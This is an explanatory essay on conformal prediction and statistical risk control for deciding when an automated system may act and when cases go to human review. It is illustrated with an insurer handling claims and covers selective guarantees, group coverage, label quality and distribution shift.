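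The same rate can also have different consequences. In drug discovery, a selected molecule goes on to laboratory tests, so a false discovery wastes money but someone finds the mistake. When an insurer selects a claim for automatic payment, no one checks it afterward. Jin and Candès discuss a medical example closer to the insurance case, in which a model filters out low-risk patients and leaves the rest for careful human evaluation. The error to control in that example is the share of high-risk patients among those filtered out.

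### One method for both rates

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) introduces SCoRE, a framework that offers a guarantee for each of the two rates and extends both guarantees to any loss between 0 and 1.

The first guarantee limits what Bai and Jin call marginal deployment risk, which is the expected loss on a new case, counting the loss as zero if the system does not act. For yes-or-no errors, this is the joint error rate. The second limits selective deployment risk, which is the expected average loss among the cases in a batch on which the system acts. For yes-or-no errors, this is the false discovery rate. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal version when there is a fixed budget for total losses, and the selective version when only low-risk cases should skip review. An insurer that wants to limit its total losses might choose the marginal version,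 but one that promises claimants a low error rate in each automatically handled group needs the selective version.

SCoRE gives each new case a nonnegative number E, which Bai and Jin call a risk-adjusted e-value. If L is the case's unknown loss, the expected value of L × E is at most 1, so a large E is evidence of a small loss.

For the marginal guarantee, the system acts when E is at least 1/α. Whenever it acts, αE is at least 1, so the loss L is at most αLE. When it does not act, the loss counts as zero, which is also at most αLE. The expected value of αLE is at most α, so the expected loss is also at most α.

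For the selective guarantee, SCoRE finds the largest k for which at least k of the m new cases have an E of at least m/(αk), and the system acts on those k cases. Each contributes L/k to the average loss, which is at most αLE/m because αkE/m is at least 1. Summing this bound over all m cases gives an expected average loss of at most α.

Exchangeability makes it possible to construct such an E. The construction takes the n calibration cases and the new case, sets a cut-off on predicted risk that does not depend on their order, and adds up the losses of all cases below the cut-off. By exchangeability, each case accounts on average for at most 1/(n+1) of that total, so the new case's share multiplied by n+1 has an expected value of at most 1. Dividing this product by L gives a suitable E. Since L is unknown, SCoRE computes E for every possible loss from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest.

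The procedure reduces to conformal risk control for the marginal guarantee, so the insurer again has 49 errors. For the selective guarantee with yes-or-no errors, a small modification of SCoRE reproduces conformal selection exactly.

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on drug candidates, predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care, and machine-written X-ray reports. The X-ray test used only 100 reports for calibration, and the realised risk, averaged over 100 runs, stayed close to its target. In simulations, methods based on high-confidence bounds also kept the risk below the limit, but let the system act much less often. Those methods are designed to give a stronger guarantee, however. SCoRE's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so it does not show whether the risk is below the limit for the insurer's one calibration set.

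### How many cases must go to a person

A limit on the error rate among automated cases also implies a minimum amount of escalation. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives it in a few lines. Let μ be the average loss if the system acted on every case, M the largest possible loss on one case, and p the automation rate. If the average loss among automated cases is at most α, those cases contribute at most αp to μ. The others make up a share 1 − p of the total and contribute at most M(1 − p). So

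μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share escalated = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

In one of Kotte's examples, a model with 72 billion parameters must find all the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Its average loss is 0.24, the limit is 0.10, and a complete failure has a loss of 1. At least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of the texts must therefore go to a human reviewer. For a model with 3 billion parameters, whose average loss is 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%. Only a better model or a looser limit can reduce these minimums, not a larger calibration set or a tighter statistical bound.

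Under a joint limit, the automated cases may contribute α to μ regardless of p. The minimum is therefore slightly lower, at (μ − α)/M, which is 14% for the larger model.

To reach either minimum, the system would have to send exactly the worst cases to a person. Real confidence scores are much less accurate. The best general-purpose score in Kotte's tests was how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Depending on the dataset, it ranked a good answer above a bad one in 60% to 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

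Kotte then examined how often a rule could be certified at all, meaning that a calibration set supports the limit with 90% confidence. The test covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%. The six models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Kotte compared three ways of computing the bound:

| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Of the 88 with low variance in the loss | Of the 628 with high variance |
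|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 | 72 | 8 |

Hoeffding's bound uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses their measured variance, which makes it tighter when most losses are similar. The betting method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, case by case, that the loss will be below the limit. If the true average loss is at or above the limit, the bets cannot make money on average, and the chance of the balance ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. A rule is therefore certified with 90% confidence if its balance reaches ten units.

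None of the certified rules exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run. The low certification rates mostly reflect the models' own errors. On seven of the eight datasets, the average loss was between 33% and 80%, far above the limits. On the eighth, a task of extracting data into a fixed format, it was 3.3%, and rules could be certified without escalating anything. When Kotte raised the limit to 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for finding names and 13% for answering questions. Kotte considers such limits useful for sorting cases, but it is hard to see how a 40% error limit could justify removing review.

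The insurer can do the first check before any calibration. If its model alone would get 12% of claims wrong and the error limit for automated claims is 5%, at least 7.4% of all claims, or about 7,400 a month, must go to an adjuster. Kotte observes that the tasks that most need a guarantee are the hardest to certify.

### What counts as the correct answer

All these calculations compare the system's output with a label that someone recorded as correct. For the insurer, the label is usually an earlier adjuster's decision. A guarantee based on such labels limits how often the system disagrees with adjusters, which is a proxy for how often it treats claimants wrongly.

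Jung and colleagues state openly that their judging system's guarantee is about agreement with the majority of human annotators. For questions of taste, such as which of two summaries people prefer, there may be no other standard of correctness. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* gives a similar guarantee, but its ethics statement warns against treating the guarantee as an absolute certificate of correctness and says that human oversight remains important when the stakes are high.

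In medicine, there is usually a correct diagnosis, but it can be hard to establish. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. The usual practice is to calibrate on the most common diagnosis as if it were certain. If three of five doctors say eczema and two say psoriasis, the label is eczema. When Stutz and colleagues calibrated on such labels for 72% coverage, coverage of the experts' opinions fell short by 10% on average.

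They instead keep the disagreement in the data by drawing several labels at random for each calibration case, in proportion to the experts' opinions, so the example above would be labelled psoriasis about 40% of the time. This closed the gap, but the guarantee still refers to what experts would say, because nobody observes the patients' true conditions, which would take invasive and costly tests to establish.

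In the X-ray experiment by Bai and Jin, a program called CheXbert extracts 14 findings from the machine-written report and from the radiologist's report, and the loss depends on where the two lists differ. The bound therefore covers differences between CheXbert's readings of the two reports, rather than errors about the patient's condition. If the radiologist and the model both missed a tumour, the loss for that finding is zero.

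Bad labels make these methods more cautious when the mistakes are random. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that flipped calibration labels at random. With 10% of labels flipped, the system answered 8.5% of questions, down from 84.9%, and never exceeded its error limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a similar test with an automatic checker that gave wrong verdicts. As the share of flipped verdicts rose from zero to 20%, the share of cases the system acted on fell from 59.8% to 35.0%, and its risk stayed below the limit.

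If the system is wrong on 5% of cases and 10% of labels flip at random, it appears to be wrong on 14% of cases. These are the 4.5% where it is wrong and the label did not flip, plus the 9.5% where it is right and the label did flip. The threshold is cautious because it tightens to account for this higher apparent error rate.

But this depends on the labels being wrong independently of the system. A model trained on adjusters' past decisions is likely to learn their mistakes too. If adjusters wrongly refuse a certain type of water damage claim and the model does the same, those refusals count as correct in the calibration data, so the measured error rate is too low and the threshold too lenient. A model that copied the adjusters perfectly would have a measured error rate of zero, even though it made every mistake they did.

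If the system disagrees with adjusters on 5% of automated claims, and adjusters would have been wrong on 8% of all automated claims, then without further information the system's true error rate could be anywhere from 3%, if every disagreement corrects an adjuster's mistake, to 13%, if every disagreement adds a new one.

The insurer can narrow this range by asking a panel of senior adjusters to decide the 999 calibration claims again, with more time and without seeing the original decisions. The guarantee would then limit disagreement with the panel, whose decisions are probably closer to the truth than the original ones.

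## Averages, groups and individual cases

Even a guarantee that limits the right error limits only its average. If 5% of the insurer's automated claims go wrong, the errors may fall evenly on everyone or mostly on a few kinds of claimant, and both outcomes are acceptable under premise 2. How much an average can hide depends on what is averaged, which differs across the four guarantees below, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

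| Guarantee | What 95% means for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Marginal | The sets contain the correct answer for 95% of claims, averaged over all claims and all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn |
| Calibration-conditional | With a stated confidence, the threshold from the one calibration set it did draw covers at least 95% of claims |
| Group-conditional | The sets contain the correct answer for 95% of claims within each listed group, such as owners of mobile homes |
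| Input-conditional | The sets contain the correct answer for 95% of claims that look exactly like this one to the model |

Coverage guarantees do not form a strict order from weaker to stronger. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, treats the calibration set and the new case as separate things to hold fixed. A guarantee can apply to the calibration set actually drawn but only on average across claimants, or to every group but only on average across calibration sets. An organisation that plans to stop checking cases needs a guarantee that applies both to its own calibration set and to every group.

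### The luck of the calibration draw

The insurer's true coverage follows a Beta distribution across possible draws of its 999 calibration claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain this through the ranks of the scores. If we replace each calibration score with the share of all claims that score lower, these shares behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true coverage is the 950th smallest of the 999 shares.

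For n calibration claims, the parameters of the distribution are (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), provided that both are whole numbers. The mean is 1−α for any n, but the standard deviation is √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), which shrinks slowly as n grows. With α at 5% and 100,000 claims a month:

| Calibration claims | Standard deviation of true coverage | True coverage in the unluckiest tenth of draws | Missed claims a month in those draws |
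|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | Below 92.1% | Over 7,900 |
| 999 | 0.7 points | Below 94.1% | Over 5,900 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | Below 94.7% | Over 5,300 |

About one in 40 random samples of 99 calibration claims produces a threshold that misses the correct answer on more than 10% of claims, twice the error rate the insurer chose. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With that many cases and a 90% target, the true coverage is usually between 88% and 92%.

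Medical datasets are often much smaller. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, December 2025) argues that the usual guarantee has little practical meaning when the calibration set is small. The theorem holds for calibration sets of any size, as advocates of conformal prediction often point out, but a hospital would see the theorem's average coverage only if it kept recalibrating on fresh data. In practice, it calibrates once, or rarely, and then uses the same threshold for many patients.

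Kladny and colleagues tested this with a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types, using a target of 90% coverage. With ten calibration images, coverage fell below 85% for 19% of calibration sets. The Beta distribution predicts 19.7%, because the threshold is then the largest of the ten scores, and the chance that it covers less than 85% of cases is 0.85¹⁰. They found no such shortfall with 200 calibration images.

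They exempt methods that bound the risk for the calibration set actually drawn, such as risk-controlling prediction sets. But those methods cannot make a small sample more informative, so they compensate with larger prediction sets. With 99 claims, α at 5% and 90% confidence, the exact binomial calculation allows the insurer one miss, while the conformal rule allows four. With fewer than 45 claims, even a threshold at the largest calibration score cannot meet the 90% confidence requirement, so every set has to contain every possible answer.

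*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism from aeronautical engineering. An engineer may want to know how far to trust a model's predictions for one region of an aircraft, but have only a few computationally intensive simulations of that region. The paper proposes a guarantee about the coverage of a single calibrated predictor. This guarantee approaches the standard one as the dataset grows.

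This becomes a serious problem when an insurer divides its 999 calibration claims into groups, but not when the insurer cares only about the total number of errors.

### How unevenly errors can fall

Suppose 5% of claims come from owners of mobile homes, and the prediction sets never contain the correct answer for these claims but always contain it for the rest. Overall coverage is then exactly 95%. Calibration would not reveal the problem, because about 50 of the 999 calibration claims would come from mobile-home owners and the conformal rule allows 49 misses.

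A group that makes up a share π of all claims can have a miss rate as high as α/π, up to a maximum of 100%. When α is 5%, this is 50% for a group with 10% of the claims and 20% for one with 25%. Limiting the error rate among automated claims does not prevent errors from concentrating in one group. If the insurer automates 80,000 claims and keeps this rate at 5%, all 4,000 wrong decisions could still go to owners of mobile homes.

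Such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder ones arise whenever a model is worse at some kinds of case than others. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with α at 5%. Over eight runs, the sets missed the true label for 5.75% of all messages, but for 3.64% of legitimate email and 9.06% of spam. The rate was also lower for messages with many dollar signs (2.86%) than for the others (6.70%).

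*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports larger coverage gaps between groups of people. In one experiment, a model identified people's occupations from photographs, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage over the whole test set was 89.7%, but the best- and worst-covered age groups were 11.4 percentage points apart.

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) studied which images a standard conformal method fails to cover in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. Among images that the classifier got wrong, coverage fell as the classifier's confidence rose. This is a problem for an accept-or-escalate rule, which automates the cases where the model's confidence is high. If the model makes high-confidence errors on mobile-home claims, those claims will skip review along with the easy ones.

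Finding such gaps takes a lot of labelled data. If an insurer checks 50 claims from a group whose true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about three points. Among 20 groups of this size, a few will appear to have poor coverage by chance, and a group whose coverage really is poor may appear to have adequate coverage.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, use the data more efficiently by training a second model to predict, from a case's features, whether its prediction set will contain the correct answer. If every case had the same 95% chance, the best possible prediction would be 95% every time. If the second model does better than that constant prediction on fresh cases, it has therefore found a pattern in the misses.

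The size of the improvement also estimates the average gap between an individual case's coverage and the target. In one of the paper's illustrations, this was about 7.6 points for a standard conformal method. The estimate tends to be too low because the second model may fail to capture some patterns. An insurer that finds a gap this way therefore has good evidence of uneven coverage, but finding no gap may only mean that the second model was poor.

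### Why no method can cover every individual

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves that no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for every exact input, which would have ensured at least that coverage in every group. The result applies to methods that learn from a finite number of cases and whose guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data, when inputs are so detailed that any particular one has zero probability of occurring again. Vovk gave a version that also applies to classification.

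Under these conditions, each possible answer must enter the prediction set with a probability of at least 1−α, even if it is implausible. With four possible answers and α at 5%, the insurer's sets would hold at least 3.8 answers on average, the same as if its scores were pure noise. If the model predicted a number, such as the cost of a repair, the intervals would usually be infinitely long.

The proof compares two worlds that no one could tell apart using the calibration data. Suppose a method often leaves "refuse" out of the set for some kind of claim. We can pick a range of these claims so narrow that it contains only one claim in a million. The second world is identical to the first, except that "refuse" is always the correct answer in this range.

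A sample of 999 claims has a 99.9% chance of containing none from the range, so the method will almost always receive the same data in both worlds and produce the same sets. In the second world, those sets would miss the correct answer too often for claims in the range, which violates the guarantee. To meet the guarantee in both worlds, the method must nearly always include "refuse". The same reasoning applies to every other answer.

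It also applies directly to automation. Suppose the insurer wanted a joint error rate of at most 5% for every exact claim, under any distribution. Under some distributions, the system's answer to claims in the narrow range is always wrong, so the rule would have to send such claims to an adjuster at least 95% of the time, even if they looked easy. If the insurer instead wanted an error rate of at most 5% whenever the system acts on a given claim, the system could almost never act.

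There are two ways around the theorem. The first works when exact inputs recur. If customers claim for lost parcels on a form with three tick boxes, there are only eight possible inputs, and the insurer can calibrate each on past claims with the same boxes ticked. The second is to make an assumption about the distribution, such as that similar claims tend to have similar answers. Lei and Wasserman show that under such assumptions, coverage can approach the target for every input as the data grow. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption the insurer cannot fully check, and freedom from such assumptions was one of the main attractions of conformal prediction. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews similar impossibility results for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

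*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The sets would then miss the correct answer on at most 0.5% of all claims, so even if every miss fell on a group with 10% of the claims, that group's miss rate would be at most 5%. This would move the insurer's threshold from the 950th smallest score to the 995th and send many more claims to adjusters.

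Barber and colleagues proved that for numerical predictions with continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this crude one. This is because the guarantee must hold for every group, including arbitrary ones, such as a patchwork of unrelated claims that the model happens to predict least accurately. Useful guarantees are possible if the insurer lists a limited number of groups beforehand, or restricts them to a simple form, such as all claims within some distance of a given one.

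### Calibrating by group

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each listed group separately. The method then compares a new claim from a mobile home only with calibration claims from mobile homes, and the usual proof applies within the group. When Vovk did this for legitimate email and spam, the average miss rates became 5.10% and 5.15%. The share of messages with two labels in their set rose only slightly, from 0.41% to 1.15%, because the filter was already accurate.

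The drawbacks are greater for smaller groups. With 50 calibration claims from mobile homes, the threshold is the 49th smallest score. Across random draws of those 50 claims, the group's true coverage averages 96.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and falls below 90% about 3% of the time. With fewer than 19 claims, the threshold is infinite and every claim from the group goes to an adjuster. Vovk suggests keeping at least 100 cases in a typical category.

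The insurer can fix this shortage by labelling more claims from the group. Separate calibration does not require the groups to appear in their natural proportions, so the insurer could add 949 past claims from mobile homes without also labelling 18,000 others. But it has to know which group each new claim belongs to, so it cannot calibrate by ethnicity if it does not record its customers' ethnicity.

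Separate calibration also requires groups that do not overlap, but people belong to several at once. A claimant may be over 70, live in a mobile home and have water damage. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, which leaves an average of 31 calibration claims for each.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, offer a method for overlapping groups. They start from an equivalent definition of exact input-conditional coverage. Let C be 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let f be any function of the input X. Coverage is exactly 1−α for every input if and only if

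E[f(X) · (C − (1−α))] = 0 for every function f

No method can meet this condition for every function f, so the guarantee covers only a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the condition reduces to marginal coverage. If the class contains, for each group, a function that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the condition requires 95% coverage in every group, even if the groups overlap.

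The method uses a threshold that varies with the claim instead of a single threshold for all claims. It might start from a base level and add an adjustment for each group the claim belongs to. The method fits these adjustments to the calibration scores and a trial score for the new claim. It does this with quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile, whereas ordinary regression estimates an average. Including the new claim in the fit makes the guarantee hold for a finite sample.

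Coverage in a group is then at least 1−α, and exceeds that level by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n+1 and the group's share of claims. With a 95% target, 999 calibration claims, three groups and a group that makes up 10% of claims, the excess is at most 3/(1,000 × 0.1), or three points, so coverage lies between 95% and 98%. With ten groups, the maximum excess is ten points, which puts the upper limit above 100%, so the sets for that group could contain almost every answer.

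Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomised version with exactly 95% coverage in each group, but whether a particular claim gets reviewed then depends partly on chance. Coverage in both versions is still an average over calibration sets. For richer classes of functions, where exact coverage isn't achievable, their method estimates how far coverage will fall short.

These methods protect only the groups that someone thought to list. Kaur and colleagues try to avoid this limitation by applying the approach of Gibbs and colleagues to two signs that a model may be overconfident, which are its confidence in its prediction and a trust score. The trust score compares the new case's distance to the nearest training example of a different class with its distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. On photographs of skin conditions, this improved coverage across skin types without using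 any record of skin type, but it does not guarantee coverage for each type.

### Equal coverage, unequal review

A separate threshold for each group changes whose claims get reviewed. Suppose the pooled threshold is 0.80, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set, but claims from mobile-home owners need a threshold of 0.95 to reach 95% coverage, which lowers the minimum probability to 0.05. One of these owners files a claim with probabilities of 0.90 for paying in full, 0.07 for paying in part and 0.03 for refusing. Under the pooled threshold, the set contains only "pay in full" and the system pays. Under the group's threshold, the set also contains "pay in part", so the claim goes to an adjuster.

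In *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, Tasar (2025) measured this effect on six datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, using an accept-or-escalate rule with a 90% coverage target. Calibrating each group separately widened the gap in escalation rates between groups in all six datasets. On one income dataset, it reduced the coverage gap between men and women from 5.0 to 1.2 percentage points but increased the escalation gap from 5.1 to 12.9 points.

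The benefit was less consistent than the drawback. Coverage gaps shrank in two datasets, stayed the same in one and grew in three. Tasar reports that the average gap fell from 3.2 to 2.3 points, but a simple average of the six published results shows a fall from 2.4 to 2.2. The worst case was a German credit dataset with fewer than 100 calibration cases per group, where the coverage gap grew from 3.5 to 5.7 points and the escalation gap from 6.1 to 24.7. Small calibration sets probably explain much of this, because chance affects each group's threshold separately.

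Cresswell and colleagues found a related problem when people make every decision with the help of prediction sets. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: identifying occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, and emotions from recorded speech. Some participants worked without prediction sets, while others saw sets produced with a single threshold for all groups, with a separate threshold for each group, or by a non-conformal method.

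On the photographs, separate thresholds reduced the coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 points. But the gap in average set size grew from 0.75 to 3.16 answers, and larger sets are less helpful. With pooled thresholds, the sets raised participants' odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and 8% for those of older people. With separate thresholds, they raised the odds by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for those of older people.

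The figures for older people are not statistically significant on their own, but separate thresholds widened the gap between the most- and least-helped groups in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set size, or the frequency of single-answer sets, instead of coverage.

That advice does not carry over easily to a system that acts alone. In their experiments, a person saw every case, and larger sets helped that person less. Under an accept-or-escalate rule, a larger set sends the case to a person who would otherwise not see it. If the insurer made single-answer sets equally common in every group, it would automate more claims in the group where its model is worst. Tasar leaves open whether extra escalation is a burden or a protection, and in the insurer's case it is both. Owners of mobile homes would wait longer for their money but be less likely to receive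 the wrong amount. If adjusters are slow or no more accurate than the model, these owners would face the delay without the benefit.

Equal coverage also does not ensure equal error rates among automated claims, which no one reviews. Suppose coverage is 95% in both groups, but the system automates 80% of claims from ordinary houses and 40% of those from mobile homes. Wrong automatic decisions could make up as much as 5% of all claims in each group, which is 6.25% of automated claims for houses and 12.5% for mobile homes. To protect unreviewed claimants equally, an insurer has to limit the error rate among automated claims in each group, for example by running conformal selection separately for each.

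### One person and the average

Barber and colleagues illustrate the objection to averages with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The patient wants a prediction that is reliable for her own circumstances. More accurate predictions for other patients may balance out the errors in hers, but they don't help her. A claimant whose claim was wrongly refused could likewise object that the 95% of claims that went well don't help him.

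One difficulty is deciding which average applies to the claimant. Suppose the system is right on 97% of claims from her region, 93% of claims for water damage and 88% of claims from people over 70, and her claim belongs to all three groups. None of these percentages is the only correct probability that the system is right about her claim. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn observed that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each of which may have a different frequency.

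Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it leaves a trade-off between using only claims that closely resemble hers and having enough data. The calibration results show that a class with 99 past claims gives a coverage figure that is uncertain by a couple of points, while a class with ten gives almost no information. The impossibility theorem applies to the narrowest class, claims exactly like hers, because that class usually contains no past claims.

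Even a reliable frequency may be the wrong basis for some decisions. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any given spectator probably got in without paying, but it seems unjust for a court to hold one of them liable on that evidence alone. An insurer is in a comparable position when it refuses a claim or opens a fraud investigation because similar claims are usually bad. Automatically paying a claim in full is easier to defend, because the claimant has nothing to complain about and the insurer bears the cost of a mistake. But the BMW system that Haas and Hüllermeier studied automated refusals most readily.

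The main reply to the objection is that the insurer cannot avoid averages. It needs some policy for deciding 100,000 claims a month, and having an adjuster check every claim also produces an average error rate, which may differ between groups. Adjusters also rely on reference classes when they judge a claim by their experience of similar ones. Suppose that full review produces 8,000 wrong decisions a month and partial automation produces 5,000. An insurer that rejects automation because it offers no individual guarantee would accept 3,000 more wrong decisions a month, even though full review doesn't offer that guarantee either.

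Another argument for partial automation is that it serves each claimant's own interest. Before anyone knows which claims will be decided wrongly, a claimant chosen at random has a 5% chance of a wrong decision under partial automation and an 8% chance under full review. She should therefore prefer partial automation, even if her own claim is later decided wrongly.

This argument is persuasive only if claimants cannot predict who will be unlucky. Suppose that wrong decisions for the 5,000 owners of mobile homes rise from 400 to 2,500 a month, while the total falls from 8,000 to 5,000 because other claimants receive fewer. An owner who knows these figures can see that automation raises her own risk from 8% to 50%. Her higher risk will not even out over time either, because her next claim will come from the same mobile home.

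So the reply justifies using averages, but not a single average over everyone. Premise 2 is much easier to defend if the insurer limits the error rate separately in each group whose members could foresee a higher risk, and keeps reviewing claims from groups where it has too little data to do this. To conclude with 90% confidence that a group's error rate among automated claims is below 5%, the insurer needs to check at least 45 of those claims and find no errors. Even if the true rate is only 2%, a sample of 45 will contain an error about 60% of the time, and the insurer will then need a larger sample.

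## When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Premise 3 is that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Shuffling old claims doesn't make future claims exchangeable with them. An insurer sets the threshold using last year's claims and applies it to next month's, and a hurricane, a court ruling or a software update may change the claims in between. A system's decisions can also shift its own data, but these outside changes would happen even if adjusters still reviewed every claim.

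### Inputs, answers and scores

After a hurricane, more of the incoming claims concern storm damage, but the correct answer to any given storm claim is the same as before. Statisticians call this kind of change in the inputs covariate shift.

A court ruling can change the correct answer for a given input. If a court decides that a standard policy wording covers mould, the insurer has to pay claims that look the same as those it rightly refused last year.

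Finally, the model's scores can change while the claims and their correct answers stay the same. A vendor's update might give the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on a claim where the old version gave it 0.9. The scores can also change when the model sees different information alongside the claim. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when language models calibrated on cases they answered alone saw other agents agree on a wrong answer.

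These changes differ in how easily the insurer can notice and repair them.

| Change | Can the insurer see it without new labels? | Simplest repair |
|---|---|---|
| More storm claims | Yes, in the mix of incoming claims | Give storm claims more weight in the calibration |
| Mould ruling | No, because the claims and the model's outputs look the same as before | Have adjusters decide the calibration claims again under the new rule |
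| Model update | Yes, by running the new version on stored claims | Recompute the threshold from the new scores |

The model update is the easiest to fix, because the claims' labels remain correct whichever model scores them. The ruling is the most dangerous for an insurer that relies on automatic monitoring, because a dashboard that tracks the types of claim, the model's confidence and the automation rate would show nothing unusual while the system kept refusing mould claims.

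### How much coverage a change can cost

Suppose storm claims make up 10% of the calibration claims, and the threshold covers 77% of them and 97% of the rest. Overall coverage is 95%. If a hurricane raises the share of storm claims to half, coverage falls to 87%, and the sets omit the correct answer on 13,000 of 100,000 claims instead of 5,000. Calibrating storm claims separately would prevent this, because 95% coverage in each group gives 95% overall for any mix of the two, provided that storm claims themselves have not changed.

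In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues give a bound that applies to changes of any kind. They measure change by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let dᵢ be the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. If the cases are independent, ordinary conformal prediction satisfies

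coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2(d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

The proof works by swapping the new case with one of the calibration cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change their joint distribution. Otherwise, the total variation distance limits how much the swap can change it. The factor of 2 appears because the swap moves two cases.

Suppose the insurer collected its 999 calibration claims evenly over the past 12 months, and claims drift by half a percentage point a month. The distance is 0.5 points for last month's claims, 1 point for those from the month before, and 6 points for the oldest. The average is 3.25 points, so the bound limits the loss in coverage to 6.5 points. Coverage is therefore at least 88.5%, and the sets could miss up to 11,500 claims a month instead of 5,000.

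The calculation is simpler for a sudden change that comes after all the calibration claims. Coverage is the probability of an event, so a distance of 3 points can lower it by at most 3 points, from 95% to 92%. The insurer could keep coverage at 95% or higher after any sudden change of this size by aiming for 98%, which would move its threshold from the 950th smallest score to the 980th.

Both calculations can greatly overstate the loss of coverage. In the hurricane example, the share of storm claims rises from 10% to 50%, so the distance is at least 40 points, but coverage falls by only 8 points. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares the distributions of the scores instead of the full cases, so a change in details that the model ignores does not lower the guaranteed coverage.

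The bound adds to the error rate, which matters most for very strict limits. If α is 0.1%, a sudden change of one percentage point could raise the miss rate to 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

The main difficulty is that the insurer does not know the distances. They depend on the correct answers as well as the claims, so even a complete record of incoming claims would not show the effect of the mould ruling. Barber and colleagues leave open whether the data itself could be used to determine if the loss of coverage is likely to be large. They also point out that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new cases are nothing like the old ones.

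### Giving recent cases more weight

The insurer can lose less coverage to drift by giving recent claims more weight. Barber and colleagues' method gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone sees the data. The threshold is then a weighted percentile of the scores, and the bound on lost coverage uses a weighted average of the distances.

If the insurer in the drift example keeps only the last three months of claims, the average distance falls from 3.25 points to 1, and the guaranteed coverage rises from 88.5% to 93%. However, this leaves only about 250 claims for calibration, so true coverage varies more between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points compared with 0.7 for all 999 claims.

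Weights can also decline gradually, for example by 1% with each step back in time. After a sudden change, these weights limit the loss of coverage to 0.99 raised to the power of the number of labelled cases since the change. That limit is hardly useful after 100 cases, when it is 37 percentage points, but it falls to 4.9 points after 300. The insurer therefore needs a few hundred new adjuster decisions before the guarantee is useful again.

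Barber and colleagues tested these weights on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%. Most of the shortfall occurred during a long middle stretch when transfers were more erratic. The declining weights raised coverage to 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the same records, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

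The guarantee still holds with fixed weights if the data turn out to be exchangeable. An insurer that suspects drift can therefore use them without proving that the drift exists.

### Weighting by what has changed

If the insurer knows how its inputs have changed, it can correct for the change exactly. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data.

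In the hurricane example, storm claims have become five times as common, so each gets a weight of 5. Other claims have fallen from 90% of the total to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.56. At the old threshold, the calibration set contains 49 misses, about 23 of them storm claims. The weighted misses add up to about 130 out of a total weight of 1,000, or 13%, which matches the miss rate after the hurricane. The method then raises the threshold until the weighted misses, plus the new claim's weight, make up at most 5%.

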